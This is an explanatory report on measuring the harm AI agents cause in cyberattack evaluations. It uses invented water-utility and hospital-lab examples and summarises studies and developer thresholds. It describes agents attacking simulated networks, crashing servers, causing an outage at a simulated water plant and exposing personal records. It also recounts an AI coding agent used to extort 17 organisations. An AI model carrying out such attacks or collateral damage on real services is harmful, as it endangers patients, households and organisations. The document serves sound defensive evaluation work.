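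An organisation that wants to test itself may already have a staging environment, a private copy of its service on which engineers try out changes. AISI had several AI models attack one whose defences and detection systems "exactly mirror" those of the live service, and every model found something worth fixing. Such a test uses the organisation's own software and alarms without endangering its customers. But nobody depends on the copy, so its failure has no mission effect unless the evaluator gives it something to do. Good copies are also scarce because, as *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* points out, engineers would usually rather spend time securing the live system than keeping a copy up to date.

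The evaluator can put a load on the service with simulated users, which are programs that log in, send messages or request payments at about the rate people would, and then count how many requests fail. This works best for services like a benefits office, where failed payments are easy to count. But a program won't phone the help desk because its screen looks odd, and it will keep retrying a broken form long after a person would have gone to the office. Simulated users can therefore make an intrusion look harder to detect than it is, and an outage look worse than it would be for people who can find another way to get their money. They also fall for fraudulent emails only as often as the evaluator has decided in advance.

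Replaying traffic recorded on a real network is another way to make a range look busy. The agent has to pick out what matters, and defenders have to spot the agent among thousands of ordinary connections. But a recording doesn't react to anything. If the agent stops the pumps, recorded sensor messages will continue to report normal pressure. Replayed traffic is therefore good background for a test of stealth, but it's useless for measuring the mission effect. An observant agent might also notice the contradiction and conclude that it is in a test. (A recording from a real organisation may contain its customers' data as well, so the evaluator would have to remove that first.)

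For a physical service, the main saving comes from a process simulator, a program that calculates what the equipment would do. At the water utility, it would calculate the tank's level from the pumps' output and the households' demand. The evaluator can reset it between runs, which isn't possible with a burst pipe. However, it can show only the failures its developers anticipated. A simulated controller may also accept commands that a real one would reject, as one of Booz Allen's controllers at first rejected a command to stop. Pumps also fail for ordinary reasons, so if the utility has records of a past breakdown, the evaluator can use them to check part of the simulator without an attack. The simulated pressure should fall about as fast as the real pressure did.

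A run can last many hours, so an agent that starts in the evening might reach the pumps during peak morning demand in one run and after lunch in the next. The outages would then differ even if the attacks were identical. The evaluator could set the simulator's clock to the same hour whenever an agent reaches the controller, or test the attack at several times of day and report all the results.

Scripted defenders are programs that follow fixed rules, such as disconnecting a machine 30 minutes after its first alert. They respond the same way every time, so evaluators can use them to compare models fairly. But the choice of rules partly determines the result. In the invented case, every extra hour before a technician starts the pumps adds 9,000 household-hours to the loss, so evaluators should run the test with several delays. If the loss is serious with all of them, the exact delay hardly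 matters. If the loss ranges from nothing to half a day, the outcome depends on the defenders, and a single figure would be misleading.

A language model could play the defender instead. Unlike a script, it could investigate an odd login or change its plan when the first one fails. But the score would then depend on two models. A better defending model would make the attacking model seem weaker, so the evaluator should keep the same defender for as long as the scores need to be comparable. An AI defender also makes the effect on the mission harder to judge, because nobody knows whether it would shut systems down as readily as nervous night-shift staff would.

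Evaluators can use different substitutes at different stages. They could run an agent dozens of times against a simulator and scripted defenders, choose one or two of its attacks, and repeat only those with real staff. To save more money, they could replay the agent's recorded commands instead of running it again. The staff would still face an attack that an AI had carried out, and the evaluators could choose when it happened. But replayed commands can't adapt to find another way in when the staff block them, so the agent would seem easier to stop than it is.

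## Judging what a run did to the mission, with a worked example

When a run ends, the evaluator has a log of the agent's commands and, on a good range, a record of how well the service worked. The evaluator then has to work out what harm the agent's actions did to the mission.

This example uses an invented hospital laboratory. Its machines test blood samples and send the results to a server, which passes them to the wards. Doctors use the results to decide, for example, whether a patient needs a transfusion. The laboratory's mission is to deliver correct results in time. An evaluator builds a copy of the laboratory's network, and two AI agents attack the copy.

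### Measuring the loss

The best evidence is a direct measurement of the service. The evaluator can record when each simulated result is ready and when a ward receives it. If a technician reads a result out over the phone, it counts as delivered, because the doctor has it even though the server is down. The evaluator should also do a few runs without the agent, since laboratories deliver some results late on ordinary days.

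In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a small student project at Stanford, Ho tried this kind of measurement. Four AI models each spent 30 minutes looking for weaknesses in a simulated business website and another 30 in a simulated water-treatment plant. Their instructions included rules for their conduct during the test. Every 20 seconds, a program checked whether the service still worked for a normal user and, at the plant, whether the chemicals were at safe levels. Availability was the share of checks that passed.

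At the plant, Claude Haiku found 8 of the 10 known weaknesses, twice as many as the other three models combined. But the plant worked properly for only about 5 of the 30 minutes in Haiku's run, an availability of 17%. The other models kept availability at 100%. Ranking the models by weaknesses found would put Haiku first and leave out the outage.

The website results show that measuring availability isn't enough either. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 8 of the website's 11 weaknesses without interrupting the service, but it exposed personal records 21,619 times, counting repeats. Similarly, an agent might copy every patient's file from the hospital laboratory without delaying any test results. An evaluator who cares about secrecy needs to measure it separately.

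Ho ran each model only once in each setting, so Haiku's outage may have been bad luck. Ho also converted exposures and unsafe actions into a risk-management score of 1 ÷ (1 + L), where L is a weighted total of the harm. Models with no recorded exposures or unsafe changes scored 0.69 rather than 1, which implies L was 0.45. The counts published with the scores don't explain this penalty. The counts are also easier to interpret, so a hospital would learn more from "21,619 exposures" than from the accompanying score of 0.0002.

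### Estimating what the range can't show

The laboratory range has no patients, so the evaluator can't measure how late results affect their treatment and has to use a simulation or expert judgment instead. A simulation suits questions with a known mechanism, such as how many results pile up during a stoppage. Asking doctors is better for questions about treatment decisions, which depend on what a doctor would do with the information available.

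The Department of War's guide to table-top exercises has useful instructions for writing such estimates down. The rater first describes how the operators would respond and what would happen to their mission, not what happened to the computers. At the hospital, the rater would write "Emergency doctors get no blood results for three hours and treat the most urgent patients without them" rather than "database offline." The rater then picks the matching level and copies its description word for word from the scale, which makes it harder to invent an extra level, such as three and a half, for an awkward case.

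Before anyone mentions levels, an evaluator should also ask each expert for the shortest, most likely and longest plausible delay in minutes. Two experts who expect delays of 2 hours and 20 minutes and 2 hours and 40 minutes nearly agree, but their estimates fall at levels 4 and 5 on the delay scale, which sounds like a real disagreement.

The experts should do this soon after the run. The guide warns that memories fade, and that an analyst may need up to three weeks just to organise the notes from an exercise. It also recommends testing as the most effective way to resolve uncertainty in the estimates. If the experts disagree about how long a database takes to restore, the evaluator can delete the one on the range and time the restoration.

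A single finding can mix several kinds of evidence, so the evaluator should label each part. This is how the record of one of agent B's runs might look:

| Part of the finding | What the record contains | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An office computer and an ordinary user's password | White card |
| Attack | Malformed requests crash the database server at 2:11 a.m. | Measured |
| Delay | No results reach the wards until 5:11 a.m. | Measured |
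| Results held up | 180, at 60 an hour | Simulated |
| Effect on patients | Two or three urgent treatments start late | Estimated by two emergency doctors |

This finding combines three hours measured by the clock with a guess by the doctors, so labeling all of it "measured" or all of it "estimated" would hide that the evidence for the three hours is stronger.

### Recording white cards

The password in that record is a white card if the agent is playing an outsider, because the agent never had to steal it, but it is part of the role if the agent is playing a dishonest employee. Many AI tests begin this way, as both of AISI's early ranges did. For each white card, the evaluator should record what the agent received, when and why, and which later results depend on it.

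The last of these matters most when the evaluator helps the agent partway through a run. Suppose an agent gets from the hospital's office network into the laboratory's network on its own in 4 of 10 runs, and causes a severe delay in 3 of those. In the other 6, the evaluator lets it in, and it causes a severe delay in 3. The evaluator can accurately report that the agent caused a severe delay without help in 3 of 10 runs, or that it did so in 6 of 10 once it was inside the laboratory's network. Reporting "6 of 10" without mentioning the help would make the agent's unaided success rate look twice as high as it was.

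Even the figure of 6 in 10 needs care, because it combines agents that got in by themselves with agents that the evaluator let in. An agent that got in by itself may have learned useful things, or may have used up most of its token budget. An agent that was let in after an hour of failure might be in a worse position than one that never had to try. The evaluator should therefore publish results for each group as well as the total.

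An evaluator can also use a white card to simulate the damage. Working with a hospital's real staff, the evaluator might tell them that the database is gone, disconnect their screens and time how long they take to restore a copy from backup. This would measure the recovery fairly well, but it would not be evidence that the agent could have deleted the database.

### How hard the attack was

The US Navy's testers consider how hard an attack would be for a real enemy when they decide how serious a weakness is. OPTEVFOR's handbook gives a non-exhaustive list of five considerations. The table applies them to agent B's crash.

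| Consideration | What the testers ask | The laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | What locks or guards would an attacker have to get past? | None, because the agent worked over the network |
| Credentials | Does the attack need a special login? If it used a default password, is that password public or easy to guess? | An ordinary user's password was enough |
| Knowledge | Does the attacker need to know this particular target, or just ordinary operating systems? | The agent needed to know how this database handles requests |
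| Technical complexity | Does the attack need custom software, or can the attacker use public code? | The agent wrote a short program of its own |
| White-carded assumptions | Which of the attacker's abilities did the testers assume? | The theft of the password |

The testers weigh the answers against the mission impact they saw to judge whether a credible enemy would act this way. Two attacks that stop the same service for three hours can therefore receive different severity ratings if one requires a key to the server room and the other requires only a password from the manual.

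As with DOT&E's difficulty grades, AI makes some of these barriers lower than they look. Requiring custom software protects the hospital very little if an agent writes it during a run that costs $30. Specialised knowledge is also less of an obstacle when the agent can find and read the manual. But an agent still can't walk into the server room without a body or an accomplice, so the entry for physical access means much the same as before.

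AI evaluators should nevertheless keep difficulty out of the impact level. Navy testers have to judge how likely an enemy would be to succeed because they have time for few attempts, but an AI evaluator can run the agent ten times and count the successes. If the evaluator lowered a three-hour stoppage from level 5 to level 3 because the attack was difficult, then multiplied that level by a success rate that was low for the same reason, the difficulty would count twice. It would be better to leave the stoppage at level 5 and publish the five answers next to the success rate, so that readers can see what the attack required.

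### Damage the agent didn't do

The damage in a test may be much less than the same access would allow. OPTEVFOR's attackers, for example, hold back from destructive attacks.

An AI agent can also stop short because it has finished its assigned task, run out of tokens or reached a command that a human must approve. Its safeguards may also lead it to refuse a destructive step after it has taken control of the server. That refusal is evidence about the safeguards, but a person who takes over the same session might still harm the hospital.

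On an isolated range, the evaluator can do another set of runs in which the agent tries to stop the results for as long as possible, and then restore the machines. Where that isn't practical, attack specialists can estimate what the access would have allowed, but they need the defenders' help. An administrator's password lets an attacker delete a database in seconds, but how long the loss lasts depends on the backups and on whether the attacker could reach them too. Assuming that every captured password would shut down the hospital would be as misleading as counting only the damage in the log.

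### The raters and their agreement

Experts on attacks usually don't understand blood tests. OPTEVFOR accepts that its cyber planners may know nothing about the mission at first and makes the operational test director teach them. It also recommends asking experts on the system, for each important component, what would happen if it worked badly, didn't work at all, or had its data altered.

A laboratory technician might answer that a slow results server is a nuisance and a dead one means hours on the phone. Altered data would be the most alarming. If an attacker swapped two patients' blood groups, the results would arrive on time, but a doctor might order the wrong transfusion. That attack is level 1 on a scale based on delay. An attack specialist working alone could easily miss this.

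The evaluator therefore needs the judgment of the technicians and doctors who deliver or use the service, since they can assess the loss. The evaluator also needs network defenders, who know how quickly anyone would notice and what it would take to recover, and attack specialists, who can tell whether the agent or a fault in the range caused the damage and whether the agent could have gone further.

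In the Department of War's table-top exercises, the leader of the operational team assigns every impact level and the leader of the attackers assigns every likelihood. The analysts then meet, go through the attacks one by one and accept or change the numbers. Team members who missed the meeting can send corrections afterwards. This should catch careless mistakes, but the procedure has no step for measuring agreement. It probably also makes people seem to agree more than they do, because everyone sees the leader's number before offering their own.

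An evaluator can measure agreement by having at least two people each rate the runs before discussing them and without knowing which agent made each run. Suppose two raters read the logs of 20 runs, and each decides that 5 caused a severe delay. If both count the same 3 runs as severe and the same 13 as not severe, they agree on 16 of 20, or 80%.

That sounds good, but most runs weren't severe, so two people who assigned the labels at random in the same proportions would often agree as well. They would both say "severe" 25% × 25% of the time and both say "not severe" 75% × 75% of the time, for a total of 62.5%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

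kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625), or about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Of the 7 runs that at least one rater called severe, the raters agreed on only 3. For all five levels, the evaluator can use weighted kappa, which treats confusing levels 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than confusing levels 1 and 5.

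The raters should then discuss the runs they disagree about, but the evaluator should keep the original ratings. One rater may have assumed that a database specialist was in the building, and the other that she was asleep at home. Neither has made a mistake, but the severity of the attack depends on where the specialist is. The evaluator should report this dependence instead of averaging the two ratings.

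Raters can agree and still be wrong. To test their accuracy, the evaluator can include a few runs where the delay was measured, hide the measurements from the raters, and compare them with the raters' estimates. If the raters estimate that a crash caused a 30-minute delay, but the delay measured on the range was three hours, their estimates for the unmeasured runs deserve less trust, even if the raters agree.

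Ho's pilot reports a reliability coefficient of 0.87, which estimates how consistently the test would separate the models' safety scores across different scenarios. It does not measure agreement between raters. The scores came from fixed rules, and Ho recommends that future work check them against expert reviewers. The coefficient is also less reassuring than it looks because each model had only one run in each scenario, so the pilot can't distinguish a model that is bad at handling industrial equipment from one that had a bad run.

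### Two agents, ten runs each

The invented laboratory has a main results server and a spare, and both depend on the same database server. The evaluator has defined an attack path that ends when the agent takes over the main results server, locks out its administrators and stops the server. After a completed attack, staff take 20 minutes to switch to the spare.

Agent A completes the path in 6 of its 10 runs, and Agent B in only 2. In 5 other runs, B crashes the database server while trying to get in. Staff need 3 hours to repair the server, and the spare is useless without the database. The remaining runs of both agents cause no delay. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that nobody phones any results through.

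The evaluator scores the delays on the five-level scale from the Department of War's guide. Before the test, the evaluator decided to call level 4 or above severe. The brackets contain exact 95% intervals.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with no delay (level 1) | 4 | 3 |
| Runs with a 20-minute delay (level 2) | 6 | 2 |
| Runs with a 3-hour delay (level 5) | 0 | 5 |
| Completed attacks | 60% (26% to 88%) | 20% (3% to 56%) |
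| Severe delays | 0% (0% to 31%) | 50% (19% to 81%) |
| Mean delay per run | 12 minutes | 94 minutes |

The mean delay for A is (6 × 20) ÷ 10 = 12 minutes. For B, it is (2 × 20 + 5 × 180) ÷ 10 = 94 minutes.

A's completion rate, the usual score, is three times B's, but B delayed the hospital's results almost eight times as much. An evaluator who published only the completion rates would have recorded B's five most damaging runs as failures, alongside the three in which nothing happened.

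Ten runs are too few to show that A is harmless. Even if A caused severe delays in 31% of runs over the long term, a set of ten would contain none about one time in 40. To lower the upper limit from 31% to below 5%, the evaluator would need 72 runs without a severe delay. That many runs may be practical with scripted defenders, but not with a night shift of real technicians.

The test is better evidence that B causes more severe delays on this network than that A is the better attacker, even though the intervals for severe delays overlap. If the five severe runs had been distributed at random among the 20, all five would have belonged to the same agent only about 3% of the time. A random split of the eight completed attacks would be at least as uneven as six to two about 17% of the time, so luck more easily explains the difference in completed attacks.

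Mean delay still understates how much worse B's runs are for the wards. With 60 results an hour, a 20-minute stoppage delays 20 results. If they all go out as soon as the service returns, they arrive 10 minutes late on average, for a total of 200 result-minutes of waiting. A 3-hour stoppage delays 180 results by an average of 90 minutes, for a total of 16,200 result-minutes. A stoppage 9 times as long therefore causes 81 times as much waiting, because it delays more results and delays most of them for longer. On this measure, A averages 120 result-minutes per run and B averages 8,140.

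Doctors may not mind 81 times the waiting, since they may not need most of the results until morning. The evaluator could ask them to mark the urgent tests, and could then report the delays to those tests separately.

### If recovery takes longer

Now suppose the laboratory has no spare results server, so recovering from a completed attack takes 3 hours instead of 20 minutes. A crashed database still takes 3 hours to repair, and both agents do what they did before.

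| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attacks | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Severe delays with the spare server | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Severe delays without it | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Mean delay without it | 108 minutes | 126 minutes |

A went from no severe delays to six because the hospital lost its spare server. The earlier result of "0 of 10" depended as much on that server as on the agent. The completion rates didn't change, which is an advantage of reporting them. Separating the agent's contribution from the hospital's takes further comparisons.

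A small difference in recovery time can also change the result. Level 4 begins at one hour, so all six of A's completed attacks are below the severe range if recovery takes 59 minutes and inside it if recovery takes 61. The evaluator should report the recovery time at which the result changes along with the count, for example "A's completed attacks become severe if the laboratory needs more than an hour to recover." A hospital that has rehearsed its recovery could compare its own time with that hour, whereas a count of "0 of 10" from someone else's network would be of little use to it.

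Recovery time can even reverse which agent looks worse. If recovery from a completed attack takes r minutes, the mean delays are:

agent A: 0.6 × r

agent B: 0.2 × r + 90

The 90 minutes come from B's five crashes. The two means are equal when r is 225 minutes (3 hours and 45 minutes), and A causes more delay on average than B only when recovery takes longer than that. If a completed attack took a whole day to clean up, A's mean would be 14.4 hours and B's 6.3. A hospital with poor backups therefore has more reason to fear A, which completes more attacks, while one with a good spare server has more reason to fear B, the clumsier agent.

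### Accidental damage

Nothing in agent B's instructions required it to crash the database. Someone might object that the evaluator is giving B credit for incompetence, since causing damage by accident doesn't show skill at causing it.

This makes no difference to the mission effect. The doctors wait three hours either way, so all five crashes belong in the total. The objection is stronger when somebody uses the test to predict what an attacker could achieve on purpose. The evaluator should therefore also report how many severe delays were part of the agent's goal or a step towards it, and how many were accidents.

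The log usually helps tell them apart. If B keeps trying to log in to the database after crashing it, the crash was probably an accident. If B writes that restarting a server will interrupt the results and then restarts it anyway, the delay is a side effect that B predicted. Predicted side effects deserve their own label because a developer might train the model to avoid them. The agent's written plan is useful evidence but not proof, since it may leave out or misstate what led to the command.

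The evaluator can also replay the commands that came just before a crash. If they bring the database down every time, B has accidentally found a reliable attack, and anyone who reads the log can repeat it without any AI. If they work only once in 20 tries, the crash was closer to chance. The evaluator should repeat the replay on the version of the software that hospitals use, in case the crash happens only on the range.

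How much an accident matters depends on who is using the agent. Agent B would be a poor choice for a spy who wants to read patients' files for a year, because a crashed database draws engineers' attention, and for a criminal who needs control of the data to demand a ransom. A saboteur might prefer B to A, at least at a hospital with a spare server. A caused no severe delays, but that isn't reassuring if the saboteur could tell it to delete the database after taking over the server. To find out, the evaluator would have to give both agents that goal and run them again.

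The hospital might also use an agent to look for weaknesses in its own network. It would then mainly need to know about accidents, since the test involves no attacker but a crash could be disastrous. Ho's pilot was about this use, and the outage at the simulated water plant would have been a reason not to run Haiku on a real plant. But an agent can find weaknesses without interrupting the service, as GPT-5.1 Codex Mini's run on the website shows.

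The US military separates some of these effects when it tests its own cyber weapons. The Department of War's instruction lists battle damage and collateral damage as separate things to assess, and defines collateral damage as unintended harm to systems, people or organisations outside the target. Testers may have to look for it in neutral networks as well as the enemy's. Agent B's crash would count as collateral damage if the same database also served a blood bank across town. The delay on the hospital's own wards would fit the definition less easily, because the laboratory was the target and only the kind of damage was unplanned. An evaluator using the military's categories would need to add one for unplanned kinds of damage to the intended target.

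## From a mission effect in a test to a finding about AI risk

In the invented water case, the households would have kept their water if the agent had failed, if the tank had been full, or if a technician had been standing beside the pumps. Any one of these would have prevented the whole loss, so it makes no sense to attribute 60% of it to the agent and 40% to the slow response. The mission effect depends on the attacker, the target and the defenders together, but an evaluator can still measure how much the loss changes when only the attacker changes.

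### Changing only the attacker

Suppose an older model stops the pumps in 20% of its runs and a newer one in 60%. The table gives the average loss per run, in household-hours, for three responses by the same utility. As in the original case, the pumps stop at 1:00 a.m., and pressure becomes unsafe at 1:20 and takes 50 minutes to recover after a technician arrives.

| The utility's response | Loss per successful attack | Older model's average | Newer model's average | Difference |
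|---|---|---|---|---|
| A technician at the station restarts the pumps at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A technician arrives at 3:10 | 24,000 | 4,800 | 14,400 | 9,600 |
| Nobody arrives until 7:00 | 58,500 | 11,700 | 35,100 | 23,400 |

In every row, the newer model is three times as likely as the older one to stop the pumps, but the harm it adds ranges from zero to 23,400 household-hours. An evaluator who reports the added harm therefore has to say who was defending.

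The comparison is fair only if both models have the same starting access, tools, token budget and time limit. Developers often improve the software around a model along with the model itself. If the newer model also gets newer tools, the difference in results reflects the combined effect of the model and the tools.

Testing professional human attackers on the same range would show whether the agent can do anything that skilled people can't, and how their costs compare. To learn how much the model helps people without those skills, the evaluator also needs a trial in which such people attack with and without it.

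Suppose an evaluator recruits 60 people who have each taken one course in network security. The evaluator randomly assigns 20 to work without AI, 20 to use the best AI already on the market, and 20 to use the new model. Everyone has the same amount of time, web search and ordinary hacking tools, and scripted defenders respond the same way each time. Two people stop the pumps without AI, seven with the existing AI, and nine with the new model.

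The new model raises the success rate by 35 percentage points compared with no AI, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 57. Compared with the existing AI, the increase is only 10 points, a difference of two people that could easily be luck. A developer deciding whether to release the model needs the comparison with the existing AI. The comparison with no AI is the one for a government that wants to know how much AI has changed the threat.

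Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend measuring what attackers could do without AI and comparing models with the tools attackers already use. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, object to comparing new models only with earlier ones, because this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. Suppose a developer accepts any model that raises the success rate by up to 15 percentage points over its predecessor. Five releases that each add 10 points would all pass, even though the rate would rise from 10% to 60%. Comparing each release with what attackers could do without AI would show the cumulative increase.

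### From one attack to a year of attacks

To estimate risk from the trial, an evaluator needs to know who would use the model, how often they would attack, and how many targets resemble the one in the test. Expected harm per year is the number of attempts per year × the chance of success × the harm per success. The extra harm from AI is this product with AI minus the same product without it.

Suppose novices without AI would attack ten such utilities a year and succeed at one. If AI only raises their success rate to 45%, as in the trial, they succeed at 4.5 a year on average, and the extra harm from those 3.5 outages is 84,000 household-hours. But if AI also makes attacks so easy that novices try 50 a year, they succeed at 22.5, and the extra harm is 516,000 household-hours. Most of that increase comes from the number of attempts, which a range can't measure.

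Real incidents provide some evidence about attempts. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that security analyses by AI companies indicate that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations. This doesn't establish how many more attacks they make because of it. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in one month in 2025. One person reaching so many victims is a reason to expect more attempts per attacker, though nobody knows how many the same person would have reached without the agent.

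The attacker's aims affect both the number of attempts and the harm they do. An extortionist needs an outage long enough to make the victim pay, and may help to end it afterwards. A vandal may be satisfied with a few minutes, while someone trying to weaken a country before a war might want the longest outage possible. An evaluator can give the agent each of these goals on the range, but needs evidence from outside the test to estimate how common each type of attacker is.

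Counting attempts can reverse a ranking based on severity. Suppose each minor intrusion at the invented utility, with pressure holding throughout, costs $5,000 in overtime and new equipment. If criminals use one agent for 1,000 attempts a year and 30% of them succeed, the total is 300 × $5,000, or $1.5 million. If another agent causes a single mission failure a year, at a cost of $1 million, it does less financial damage even though its worst result is far more severe. (People might still fear the mission failure more, since a day without water can hurt people in ways that the bill doesn't include.)

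Multiplying the harm measured on one victim by the number of victims can underestimate the total when the victims share defenders. Suppose ten small utilities rely on the same contractor, who needs two hours to reach each station and restart its pumps. Multiplying the result of a test on one utility by ten gives 20 hours of downtime. But if an attacker stops all the pumps at once, the contractor restores the first utility after two hours, the second after four and the last after 20, for a total of 110 hours. An AI that lets one person attack all ten at once could therefore cause more than five times the downtime estimated from the single test.

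### Whether attackers would adopt it

Lukošiūtė and Swanda work through one estimate of risk in a case study of criminals who ask a chatbot for help. They wrote 100 technical questions based on known attack methods, without mentioning any malicious purpose. A program checked each answer for expected text or ran the script the model had written.

GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tried to help with 90% to 99% of the questions and answered 33% to 55% of them correctly. When the requests were worded to make the malicious purpose clear, the models complied with only 64% to 81% of them. Someone who saw only the compliance rates might conclude that the danger was high.

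Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk from chatbots to be moderate. Chatbots made known techniques somewhat faster to learn and use, but they didn't make attacks much cheaper or let one person attack many more victims. Complete novices still couldn't carry out a whole attack, and the chatbots didn't make new kinds of attack possible.

This judgment suited the chatbots that Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested, but it is a poor guide to today's agents. They expected the risk to rise considerably if openly available tools automated the work that ransomware criminals do after breaking in. The extortion of 17 organisations is evidence that agents could already extend what a low-skilled criminal can do. The method is still useful because an evaluator can apply the same questions to a new tool and reach a different answer.

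The estimate of harm has no factor for how long the victim's work stops, and a mission judgment would supply one. The mission effect could also improve the estimate of adoption. If a utility can restore service in ten minutes, an extortionist has little leverage over it, so a tool that stops its pumps may attract few buyers.

### Which stages become cheaper

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask where AI reduces an attacker's costs. They start by choosing seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service, based on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and on records of past breaches. They call this set a "basket of cyber goods", after the basket of purchases that statisticians use to measure inflation.

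They then divide each attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to what the attacker does after gaining control. Data from past breaches and experts' estimates of the effort involved help identify the bottlenecks, which are the stages that take attackers the most time, money or skill. Evaluators test whether AI reduces these demands and combine the results into a score for how much the model changes the resources an attack takes.

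Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of skilled work, with 10 on reconnaissance, 70 on finding and exploiting a flaw, and 20 on everything else. A model that does all the reconnaissance instantly saves 10 hours, while one that halves the work on the flaw saves 35. An evaluator who averages success rates across the stages would miss this difference.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 capture-the-flag challenges, and it solved 11. It succeeded in 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and attribution, but only 6.25% of those on exploiting flaws. They concluded that the model wouldn't enable breakthroughs for attackers. The result is now old, and the limit of 30 commands per challenge was tight, but the difference between skills supports their advice not to test exploitation alone.

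The flag challenges don't cover the harm to a victim's work. All four techniques that Rodriguez and colleagues list for the final stage involve taking data out of a network. Judging by mission effect could also count the work of keeping a service down, which may be another bottleneck. At the water utility, getting into the controller might take minutes, but keeping the pumps off might require defeating every attempt at recovery. If staff can restart the pumps with a hand switch, making the break-in easier won't make a long outage much easier to cause.

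The evaluator could also express the effect per dollar. At $50 per success, the invented agent causes 24,000 household-hours of loss, or 480 per dollar. If the utility keeps a technician at the station, the same $50 causes no loss. Rodriguez and colleagues want defenders to compare defences by the costs they impose on attackers. Comparing loss per dollar would show the technician's benefit even though breaking in still costs $50.

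### Combining the evidence in a network

Jackson and colleagues propose combining evidence from tests, incidents and experts in a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from each variable, called a node, to the variables it affects. Each node has a set of possible states and a probability for each state, which can depend on the states of the nodes that point to it. When evidence changes one probability, software recalculates the others.

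A small network for the water utility might have nodes for the attacker's model, control of the pumps, the speed of the response and a serious outage. If half of attackers use the older model and half use the newer one, an attacker's overall chance of stopping the pumps is (0.5 × 20%) + (0.5 × 60%), or 40%. Suppose that 80% of the time, nobody can reach the pumps before pressure becomes unsafe.

The network still needs the probability that a late response leads to a serious outage, and a mission judgment could supply it. Jackson and colleagues suggest counting experts' opinions as equivalent to a number of observations. If experts put the probability at 50% and their opinion counts as ten runs, it contributes five serious outages in ten runs. If nine of ten successful attacks with a late response cause a serious outage on the range, the combined estimate is (5 + 9) ÷ 20, or 70%.

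The chance that an attack causes a serious outage is then:

40% × 80% × 70% = 22%

If every attacker switches to the newer model, the chance of a serious outage rises to 34%. If the utility also halves the chance of a late response by hiring night staff, the chance of a serious outage falls to 17%, which is lower than before the switch. The network can also be used to infer from an outcome which model the attacker used. If half of attackers use each model and a serious outage occurs, there is a 75% chance that the attacker used the newer one.

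These percentages are less certain than they look. With the same test results, the combined estimate would have been 54% instead of 70% if the experts' opinion had counted as 90 runs rather than ten. An evaluator should publish the weight given to the experts' opinion and show how the estimate changes with it. A yes-or-no node for a serious outage also does not distinguish 61 minutes without water from a whole day, so the network would be more informative if that node had several lengths of outage.

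Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI attacks is often unavailable, that experts disagree, and that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products. They also found no standard method for turning test results into probabilities. They suggest checking whether a network predicts incidents from the data available before they happened. This test is demanding and could expose a badly built network. Even an accurate network wouldn't show how much risk is tolerable, which they think society should decide rather than statisticians.

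The paper's example network models phishing, and its final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email. A company can survive thousands of opened emails or lose a week's work to one, so estimating harm would require extending the network to the mission. The sample threshold for intolerable risk does include how easily victims can recover, so recovery times from a mission judgment could be used there directly.

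### What developers promise to watch for

AI developers publish thresholds at which they will add safeguards or restrict a model. The table summarises some of the cyber thresholds that Jackson and colleagues collected in January 2026, and its last column is inference.

| Developer and document | The threshold, in brief | Evidence that would bear on it directly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* v2, "High" | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Complete attacks on realistic, defended networks |
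| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* v2, "Critical" | Without human help, develops working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devises and carries out new strategies against hardened targets | Attacks on real software, or on ranges with strong defences |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* v2.2 | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated destructive attacks | Destructive effects, compared with attacks without the model |
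| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework* v3.0 | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Uplift, harm per attack and the number of attacks |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* | Automates the compromise of a well-protected corporate network, for example for ransom or theft | Complete attacks, and the theft or disruption that follows |

Companies revise these documents. Anthropic replaced its version 2.2 in February 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework that August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The table therefore records how developers have framed the problem, not every rule now in force.

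OpenAI's thresholds mainly describe what a model can do, so a good range can provide direct evidence of whether a model meets them. Google's threshold describes a risk, which also depends on victims' losses and the number of attacks. An evaluator could therefore show that a model takes over every network on a range and still not know whether it adds severe expected harm. Anthropic's older wording falls between these, since it refers to attacks that destroy something but doesn't require an estimate of how often anyone would attack.

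Meta's framework lists the compromise of a corporate network as an outcome, but names the ability to solve complex flag challenges at a professional level as the capability that would enable it. OpenAI also relied on flags when it began planning as though each new model might reach "High". It pointed to a rise in flag scores from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Such a fast rise was a sensible reason to prepare, because it suggested that older assumptions about the models would soon be wrong.

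According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI combined internal evaluations with expert assessments when it later judged that it could not rule out "Critical" for Astra. Concluding that something cannot be ruled out requires less evidence than showing that it is true. A company can reasonably act on that lower standard when the possible harm is large.

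A mission judgment would be more useful than a flag score for the next step. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company also evaluates how likely severe harm is in deployment, given its safeguards, and a flag score doesn't measure that likelihood. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly defines cyber risk to include AI that significantly increases the impact of attacks. To test for that increase, an evaluator would have to measure the impact with and without the model.

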